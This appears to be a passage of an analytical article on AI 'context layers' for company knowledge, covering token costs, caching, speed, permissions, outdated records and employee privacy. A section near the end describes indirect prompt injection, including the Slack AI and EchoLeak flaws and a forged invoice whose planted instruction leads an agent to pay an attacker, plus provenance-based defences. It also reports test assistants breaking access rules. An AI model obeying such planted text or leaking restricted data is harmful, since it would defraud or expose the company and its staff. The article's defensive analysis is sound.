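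The figures are consistent, since the ratio is 7.5 at the low ends of the two ranges and 8.8 at the high ends. Using the same model on both sides was sensible, because otherwise a cheaper model could explain the saving. But the article doesn't name the model, describe the questions, or give the number of questions or correct answers. A wrong answer can be very cheap and fast, as it would have been if an agent had raised Dana Levi's retry limit after a single search.

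The article also doesn't say who built the rival agents or how. They may have searched live or had their own store. The article doesn't say whether Uvi's 10 to 16 cents include any of the cost of preparing its store, either.

Uvi's highest figure for the rival agents is less than twice its lowest, a surprisingly narrow range. David Tepper, interviewed in McKinsey Quarterly, points out that a fixed workflow has a limited cost per run, while a true agent has no such limit because it decides as it works which tools to call and for how long. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) reports that one agent took 786 turns on a task, in a set-up where agents kept retrying failed edits. Uvi's figures may therefore be averages, or the questions may have been much alike.

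Other sellers claim smaller savings. Aviso's *Agentic Architecture Performance and Cost Benchmarking* reports that its prepared graph used 57% fewer tokens per query than agents working through MCP, so the agents used about 2.3 times as many. Atlassian claims 48% fewer tokens, a factor of 1.9. Uvi's factor of eight is high for the field, even allowing for the difference between tokens and dollars.

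### Why a long search costs so much

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software has to send the whole conversation again each time. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens, and each call adds r tokens, made up of the model's request and the results that come back. The first call then sends P tokens, the second P + r, the third P + 2r, and so on. Over T calls, the total input is

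TP + rT(T − 1)/2

The second part grows with roughly the square of the number of calls. For example, a live search with a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens, 4,000 new tokens per call and 12 calls sends 60,000 + 264,000 = 324,000 tokens. An agent with a context layer might need only two calls, one to query the store and one to read 6,000 tokens of records and answer. It would send 16,000 tokens, about a twentieth as many.

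These inputs are made up but not extreme. The live search ends with 49,000 tokens in its context window, and *SAGA* (2026) puts the usual range for complex tasks at 16,000 to 128,000. Most of the setups Yuan and colleagues tested averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, though the tasks were mainly coding, data analysis and web research, not questions about a company's past decisions.

The result depends heavily on the number of calls. The successful live search for Levi's thread took seven calls, which would send 119,000 tokens at the same sizes. The two-call case assumes that the first query returns the right record. If the agent made another call of the same size to open and check the original thread, its input would double to 33,000 tokens.

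### Paying less for text the model has already read

Most of the 324,000 tokens are repeats. For repeated text, model providers offer prompt caching, which saves the model's calculations on a prompt so that a later call can reuse them. The later call can reuse them only up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. Caching works well for a search loop because each prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end.

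In the illustration, the live search uses 49,000 new tokens and 275,000 reused ones, while the two-call agent uses 11,000 new tokens and 5,000 reused ones. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the live search costs as much as 76,500 full-price tokens and the two-call agent as much as 11,500. With this discount, the live search costs about 7 times as much as the two-call agent, down from about 20 times.

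Current prices bring it down a little further. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Saving text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same surcharge for saving text and a tenth of the normal price for reusing it. The table applies these rates and assumes the software saves all new text.

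| Pricing | Live search, 12 calls | Context layer, 2 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 324,000 | 16,000 | 20.3 |
| Reuse at a tenth, no surcharge | 76,500 | 11,500 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88,750 | 14,250 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 68,125 | 13,875 | 4.9 |

*Input for one answer, in equivalent full-price tokens (illustrative).*

At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens, the input would cost about $0.89 for the live search and $0.14 for the context layer. Both figures fall within Uvi's ranges, so those ranges are plausible for an expensive model, even against a rival that uses caching. On Claude Opus 5.5, the input would cost $0.30 for the same search and $0.06 for the context layer. The model's output would add to all of these costs.

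A real agent can come close to the full discount. Yuan and colleagues found that agents could reuse between 84.6% and 99.5% of their input, compared with 85% in the illustration. But the researchers ran fairly small models on their own server, while most companies rent models and depend on the provider's cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested rented models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on web research, with a 10,000-token starting prompt. Caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model.

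The discount is easy to lose by accident. A timestamp at the top of the prompt makes every call different from the last. Changing the list of tools or shortening old search results to save space also loses the discount on everything after the change. The saved text expires too, after five minutes with Anthropic's cheapest option. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that agents in everyday use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps, so the text can expire before the next step.

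Any context layer would therefore look good next to a badly built rival. If the live agent loaded the full tool descriptions for GitHub, Slack and Jira, its starting prompt would grow by 64,000 tokens. Even if reused tokens were billed at a tenth of the full price, the 12-call search would cost as much as about 211,000 full-price tokens, and the ratio would rise from 7 to 18. Without knowing how Uvi's rivals were set up, a buyer can't tell how much of the eightfold difference would remain after a week of tuning those rivals.

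### How many answers pay for a subscription

Stanciuc gives no price for Uvi. At the midpoints of Uvi's ranges, an answer costs $1.08 from a company-built agent and $0.13 from Uvi, a saving of $0.95. If Uvi charged $10,000 a month, a company would need about 10,500 answers a month to recover the fee. With 300 employees, that is 35 answers each, or between one and two every working day. The company would need about 17,000 answers a month at the smallest saving the ranges allow, $0.59, and about 7,600 at the largest, $1.31.

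Filling the store and keeping it current add to the cost. Two years of Slack messages for the same company would come to about 90 million tokens, which Claude Opus 5.5 could read once for $180 at Anthropic's half-price rate for work that can wait. Daily updates would cost more. Suppose the company produces 10 million tokens a day of chat, tickets, code changes, transcripts and coding sessions, and the software has a model read everything three times and write a tenth as much as it reads. That would cost about $1,900 a month with Claude Opus 5.5, or less than $50 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, which might extract decisions less reliably.

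Staff time could easily cost more than the tokens. One employee who spends a day a week maintaining connectors and permissions and correcting wrong records would add about $2,100 a month at $60 an hour. If the company also pays the fee and uses the more expensive model, it would need about 14,700 answers a month to break even. The vendor's fee may already cover some of this work, and a live search agent needs maintenance too, so only the extra work should count.

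Falling token prices make the $10,000 fee harder to recover. OpenAI charges half as much per token for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cost of both kinds of answer halved and the fee stayed the same, the break-even point would double to about 21,000 answers.

Mistakes could matter more than any of this. The $0.95 saving is less than a minute of an employee's time costs at $60 an hour. If a wrong answer wastes half an hour, a context layer that raised the error rate by 3.2 percentage points would cancel out the saving, and one that lowered it by 3.2 points would double it. The accuracy tests have found differences well above that size in both directions.

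### What companies spend on tokens

Companies have a reason to look for savings. A Fortune (2026) article on the startup Sail Research reports that companies' AI bills have tripled despite cheaper tokens, because agents use 50 to 500 times as many tokens as simple chat. According to Cockroach Labs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in June 2026 that cost had gone from never coming up to being the second most common issue he heard about from customers.

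Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Uber capped spending on tokens at $1,500 per employee per month. Research by the company Ramp found that the heaviest users of AI spent an average of about $7,500 per employee per month. 赵, in *企业AI账单失控*, summarises a Bloomberg report that Uber had used up its annual AI budget within a few months and that Walmart had also restricted some employees' AI use.

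Much of this spending may have little to do with finding company knowledge. Cox (2026) reports in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* that, according to leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, a big source of token use was people converting PDFs into presentation slides, which a context layer would not make cheaper. Shensi Ding, the chief executive of Merge, which sells a context layer, says in *Introducing the Universal Context Layer* that most of what a company spends on AI goes to working out what the company already knows, but gives no figures.

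Getting 35 answers a month would save $33 per employee, enough to cover the hypothetical subscription. That is about 2% of Uber's cap. The saving could be larger if coding agents also searched less on each task, but Uvi's published figures don't cover coding tasks. Companies can also cut costs without buying another product, by setting spending limits or using cheaper models.

### Whether speed is becoming the bottleneck

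Gilad Salinger, Uvi's chief executive, accepts that customers now talk mostly about cost. But he says that as companies give agents more complex work, "the real bottleneck becomes speed". He has an interest in this view because Uvi sells faster answers.

Part of the argument is sound. Agents have to do most of their searches one after another because each depends on what the last one found. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15% to 25% of tool calls in two common benchmarks could run at the same time as the call before them. A longer search is also more likely to hit a slow response. In the records that *SAGA* cites, a typical call to a website or online service took 0.85 seconds, but one in a hundred took 45 seconds or more. If delays are independent, an agent that makes 11 such calls has about a one-in-ten chance of waiting that long at least once.

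Waiting for tools is usually not the largest part of the delay, though. It took 16% of the total time in *SPORK*'s test with simulated company databases and 37% in its hardest web research. Even if a context layer removed all of that waiting, the agent would be at most 1.6 times as fast. *JS$^2$* (2026) likewise attributes 60% to 72% of the time in web searches, and nearly all of the time in coding, to the model. But Chang and colleagues found that tools and the environments agents work in were the main source of delay, or one of the main sources, in five of ten applications.

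Uvi's product therefore probably also has to reduce the model's work to be more than twice as fast. Yuan and colleagues found that, with caching, writing takes up at least 91% of the model's time and reading very little. Rereading a long conversation thus adds to the cost but hardly delays the answer, which may explain why the rival agents in Uvi's test cost eight times as much but took only a little over twice as long.

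The delay matters only if someone is waiting. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents that companies already use. Response times of minutes or longer were acceptable for 66% of the agents. The paper also studied 20 agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. These included voice agents, for which delay was the main difficulty. The builders' biggest problem overall was reliability. Several teams said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work.

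Those results date from 2025, and most of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Salinger's claim is about longer and more complex work, where delays could add up. But longer work also gives people a reason to do something else while they wait, and Sail Research is betting on this. Its software responds more slowly to get more work out of each chip, and is meant for agents that run unattended for hours. The company has raised $80 million, Fortune reports, more than ten times as much as Uvi.

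Speed clearly has some value, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell it. Anthropic's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for twice the price. Fast mode would raise the cost of a company-built agent's answer from $1.08 to $2.16 at the midpoint of Uvi's range, and the agent would still have to wait for Slack and Jira. If Uvi's figures hold up, a context layer would be a much cheaper way to get faster answers.

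A company can also save the results of common searches. In one search product that Chang and colleagues examined, repeated queries made up 67.3% of searches, and reusing earlier results cut total search time by 19.3%. But that product's users may repeat searches more often than one company's employees would.

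## Permissions, outdated facts and planted instructions

Uvi says employees see only information they can already access. While a message stays in Slack, Slack enforces that rule. Once software copies the message into another data store, that store has to enforce the rule for both the copy and anything a model writes from it. Stanciuc doesn't report how Uvi does this, but other suppliers have published their methods and some of the gaps in them.

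### Copied permissions and live checks

The usual method is to copy the permissions along with the text. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project that prepared briefings from sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. The software worked out which people and groups could open each file and stored their IDs with the text. A search then returned only text stored with the ID of the person asking or of one of their groups. The engineers advise against filtering after the search, because by then the application already has the data.

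Copied permissions go out of date. Suppose the software copies them every hour, on the hour, and a manager removes Ben from a private Slack channel at 10:05. Ben could keep getting answers from that channel until 11:00. Gumloop, whose product for AI agents copies permissions, tells customers it typically updates them hourly. In the SharePoint project, the customer knew about the delay and accepted it.

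The delay can also last much longer than one update. A Microsoft preview feature copies SharePoint permissions into the company's Azure search service. The next update picks up permission changes to a file that has its own permissions, but misses changes to a folder or site that its files inherit. People who lose access to a folder can still find its files through the search service until an administrator orders a full refresh.

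The alternative is to check with the source for every question. For companies that need SharePoint's full set of rules, Microsoft recommends leaving the files there and searching them directly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, combines the two methods, according to its *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026). Its software uses copied permissions to narrow the search, then checks with Google Drive that the user still has access before it writes an answer. With a check like this, Ben would get nothing from the channel at 10:06. But in the same product, permission changes for files in Amazon's own S3 storage take effect only at the next update, AWS says, so a customer has to ask about each source separately.

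A live check takes time because it sends an extra request to every source behind an answer, and it fails if a source is unavailable. When Microsoft's search service can't check permissions, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results, which is safer but leaves the agent without an answer.

Live search avoids the delay if the agent signs in with the employee's own account. With one shared account, live search is worse than a store with copied permissions, because the tools can't identify the employee who is asking. Neither approach can take back an answer Ben has already saved.

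Ordinary programming errors can also give agents access to information they aren't permitted to see. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested MemClaw, their own memory service for groups of agents, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). An agent with access only to its own group's memories could fetch another group's memory by its ID number. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only whether the memory belonged to the same customer. A day later the fault was gone, and all 36 attempts to repeat the fetch failed.

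A company trying out Uvi should therefore test direct links as well as questions. It could give test accounts different access, remove one from a private channel and time how long the account keeps getting answers drawn from that channel. In a project on the MIT business school's website, Chaker and Hakim reduce the risk by having software add the access rules to every database query. They treat the language model as untrusted, so a badly written query can't widen anyone's access.

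### Summaries of sources with different readers

Suppose Dana Levi explained the bank's limit in a private channel open to Ana and Ben, while the ticket PAY-212 is open to Ben and Carla. A model combines the two into one decision record. If anyone who can read either source may read the record, Carla learns what people said in the private channel. The safe rule is to show the record only to people who can read both sources:

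{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

The drawback is that Carla's agent sees only "max retries 3" and might raise the number to five, which is the mistake the store was supposed to prevent. Each additional source can further reduce the number of employees who can read a record. If three sources were each open to a random half of the employees, only about one employee in eight could read a summary of all three. In practice, access overlaps more because teams share channels and tickets, but a single small private channel can still hide a record from almost everyone.

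In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory that follows this rule and tested it on 2,700 invented tasks. The system chose exactly the right response, such as allowing or blocking an action, in 72.7% of tasks with the permission filter and 78.6% without it. The agents did better without the filter because they had more information, but every attempt to read a forbidden record then succeeded. A buyer who measured only accuracy would therefore prefer the version without the filter. The test used a small model from 2024, so the accuracy gap may differ with current models.

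Checking a summary for sensitive words can miss restricted information. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers. The list contains only ID numbers, so a filter that looks for personal data would pass it to the marketing agent. But the list reveals which customers have high incomes, and marketing has no right to see income data.

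One way to reduce the problem is to store each statement separately with its own permissions and combine them only when somebody asks. Ana would get the bank's limit, Carla the number of retries, and Ben both. This wouldn't help Carla, who still couldn't see the limit, and the software would have to do more work for each answer, which loses part of the benefit of preparing records in advance.

A person could also release part of the information. For example, Levi could approve a note to all engineers that reads "ask the payments team before changing this". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer's work without seeing the code changes. Such a summary deliberately has more readers than its source, so someone with authority over the source has to decide that the summary is harmless.

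Leaving that judgment to the model is risky. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants shared by many people in fictional hospitals, offices, schools and households. The assistants had the identity of the person asking and the access rules. The table shows the office results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

| What the model received | Legitimate questions answered correctly | Access rules broken | Failures to forget deleted information |
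|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Search results | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search results with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Records from Mem0, a memory product | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

Adding access rules to the search reduced violations by a third without making the assistant less useful in the office, but in the hospital the share of legitimate questions it answered correctly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. The best of these office results was still one violation in six tests, which would be unacceptable for salaries or legal advice. Software should remove forbidden text before the model receives it.

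Live search mostly avoids the problem of mixed sources. An agent using Carla's account can find the ticket but not the private channel, so it can't combine them. The problem returns if Ben's agent reads both and saves a note in a shared folder, because the note gets the folder's permissions rather than those of its sources.

### Reversed decisions

Suppose the bank raises its limit from five requests to eight, and Levi announces this on Slack. The store now has to mark the old record as outdated. Margalit and colleagues tested this in 200 cases by giving MemClaw two conflicting facts about the same thing. MemClaw stored both facts in 90 of the cases, and in all 90 it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds.

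But it often didn't store both. A filter for duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 facts before the software could compare them, and overall the service detected a conflict in only 98 of the 200 cases. Some of the rejections happened because the test's sentences were too alike, but a filter could also discard a real correction as a repeat. For example, "The bank accepts five requests" and "The bank accepts eight requests" differ by only one word.

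The task was also easier than Uvi's, because MemClaw received each fact already divided into a subject, a property and a value, while a context layer has to work these out from conversation. The newest message also isn't always right. If a colleague later writes "let's assume ten for next year's budget", the software must not replace the limit with ten.

An expiry date is a simpler safeguard. *MemOS* (2025), a design for managing the memory of AI systems, can give each stored item a lifetime. A company might give the bank's limit one year, after which the agent would have to ask somebody to confirm it. This would prompt a check of facts that everyone had forgotten, but if the limit changed next week, the agent could keep using the old one until the year was up. *MemOS* also logs who reads each item, which would help a company find out who had relied on a wrong record.

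Live search avoids outdated copies but shares the problem of conflicting sources, because the old thread is still in Slack alongside Levi's announcement.

### Errors that reach every agent

A store also changes how mistakes spread. If 5% of stored records are wrong and a live agent misreads its sources 5% of the time, both approaches give about the same share of wrong answers overall. But if 100 agents ask about the same wrong record, all 100 get the same wrong answer, while only about five of 100 live agents would get it wrong. Disagreement among the live agents might alert someone to the error. However, a company can correct a stored record once for everybody, while a live agent's misreading leaves no record to correct.

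Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge this danger in SAP's shared memory for coding agents. The model that rewrites a lesson did not do the original work, so it can't check whether the advice is right. A wrong lesson that looks normal may stay in use until enough people or agents vote against it. Dhanyamraju and Raghav say agents should treat stored lessons as advice and that a person should approve any important change.

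Links to sources let people check a record. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four linked memories and traced every chain back to its first entry, with the right author at each step, in about 0.3 seconds per step. This shows that links can be stored intact, but because the researchers supplied the links, it does not show whether a model would cite the right Slack message when it writes a record.

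Approval by a person could catch some errors before they spread. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes rules for who may turn a suggested memory into a shared one, and on what evidence, with human judgment or a formal process to settle disputes. It presents this as a design hypothesis, not a proven method. If the software wrote 200 records a day, checking them at two minutes each would take a person almost seven hours, so a company would probably reserve approval for subjects such as payments and security.

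At SAP, programmers approve their notes before a model rewrites them, so their approval does not cover the final wording. For Levi's decision, it would be safer to show Levi the finished record before asking for approval.

### Deleting a source and what came from it

If Levi deletes the Slack thread, the decision record and other summaries that used it may survive. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to deal with this without finding every copy. Each source has a counter that starts at zero, and each summary stores the counters of all its sources. When the owner corrects or withdraws a source, its counter rises to one. The next time an agent requests the summary, the software compares the stored counter with the current one and treats the summary as invalid because they differ. The software keeps the current counters separate from backups, so restoring an old backup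 can't make the summary valid again.

Hu and colleagues have not yet built *ClawMMU*, but *MAP-Graph*, which also follows records back to their sources, has been tested. In 450 tasks where someone had withdrawn permission for a source, it never allowed the action that depended on that source. A version that checked only each record's own labels wrongly allowed 39% of the actions.

*MAP-Graph* keeps the affected records so that auditors can see what happened after an incident, but that would not be enough for an employee with a legal right to have personal data erased. The *GateMem* results cover only what an assistant reveals, not whether the data is still stored. Live search handles deletion better because a message deleted from Slack won't appear in the next search, although an agent's saved notes may still contain it.

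### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but nothing in the sequence itself stops a model from following an instruction in a document. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in text an agent is likely to read, such as an email or a shared file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

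Two workplace assistants have had well-known flaws of this kind. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported that planted text could cause Slack's AI assistant to expose data from private channels. Slack released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

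Neither flaw required a separate context layer, so live search shares this risk. An agent that searches the company's tools reads the same emails and files, and it may also read web pages. But without saved notes, the planted text affects only the sessions in which an agent finds it.

A shared store can make the attack last longer and spread further. Hu and colleagues give the example of a forged invoice with an instruction to send all future payments to a new bank account. An agent saves a summary of the invoice in its memory, and weeks later an agent uses the summary to pay the attacker. By then the instruction looks like the agent's own note. If the summary is in a company-wide store, any agent that handles payments might retrieve it. But a shared store also gives the company one place to scan incoming text and remove bad records.

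Hu and colleagues say that scanning and training are not enough. Both reduce the number of successful attacks, but legitimate documents also contain instructions, and attackers have got past most published defences by adapting to them.

*ClawMMU* instead labels text by where it came from. Web pages and the results of tool calls get the lowest level, "Evidence", which an agent may read but not act on. A summary written by a model also gets the lowest level, even if all its sources rank higher, because planted text may have influenced the model. Only the owner can raise that level. When the agent tries to make a payment, the software traces the account number to the invoice and therefore blocks the payment until the owner approves it, even if the invoice has completely fooled the model.

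This protection would make a context layer somewhat less useful. Because a model writes the decision records, every record would stay at the lowest level until its owner approved it, even if it drew only on trusted colleagues' messages. Agents could need approval for many legitimate actions, and employees who see many requests may start approving them without reading them. Hu and colleagues plan to measure how often approval would be needed.

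The tests of *MAP-Graph* give some evidence that tracing sources helps. *MAP-Graph* never carried out a forbidden action in the tasks with planted or corrupted sources, while the version that checked only each record's own labels did so in 36% of them. But the test gave the software information about which sources were untrustworthy, which a real company often doesn't have. In separate tasks about risky actions, *MAP-Graph* wrongly allowed 41 of 450.

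### The privacy of employees

Uvi reads chats, meeting notes and coding sessions, which contain personal details as well as decisions. An employee may mention an illness in a meeting, complain about a manager in a chat, or ask a coding agent the same basic question five times. Some colleagues might already be able to see this, but a knowledge store makes it much easier to collect everything one person has said.

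In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, issued guidance on monitoring workers. It is relevant to context layers, though not written specifically for them. Under the guidance, employers must have a lawful basis for monitoring, tell workers what they collect and why, and assess the impact beforehand if the risk to workers is likely to be high. They should also choose the least intrusive way to achieve their purpose. A company that wants a record of engineering decisions would find it hard to justify reading every direct message.

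Asking employees for consent usually doesn't solve the problem. In a 2017 joint opinion on data processing at work, European data-protection authorities warned that employees' consent is rarely valid because they can seldom refuse their employer freely. They also said employees should be able to keep some spaces private, such as personal entries in a work calendar. For a context layer, this could mean letting employees exclude a conversation or coding session before the software copies it.

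SAP's system collects less than Uvi's appears to. It reads only files set aside for lessons, and programmers approve each contribution. Dhanyamraju and Raghav decided against comparing versions of these files on the server because SAP would have had to store or repeatedly send each programmer's raw notes. They also recommend using pseudonyms in routine records and storing real names separately, available only for documented security or compliance investigations. Managers should not use the number or timing of contributions to judge performance. Contributors should know what the system collects and how long it keeps it, and should be able to correct or remove their entries where company policy permits.

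Pseudonyms would be harder to use in a store of decisions. An agent that finds a gap in the record may need to ask Levi, and a manager may want to know whether Levi had the authority to set the limit. A company could keep names on final decisions and remove them from the earlier discussion, so that employees would not be identified with their rejected suggestions years later.

Live search avoids building a second archive of employees' conversations, but it does not prevent surveillance. In the successful search for the retry limit, the agent searched Slack for everything Levi had posted on one day. A manager could use the same tools to request a summary of Levi's whole month. Slack would limit the results to messages the manager can read, but those may be most of what Levi wrote. Whichever approach the company chooses, it needs rules on what people may ask agents to look for.
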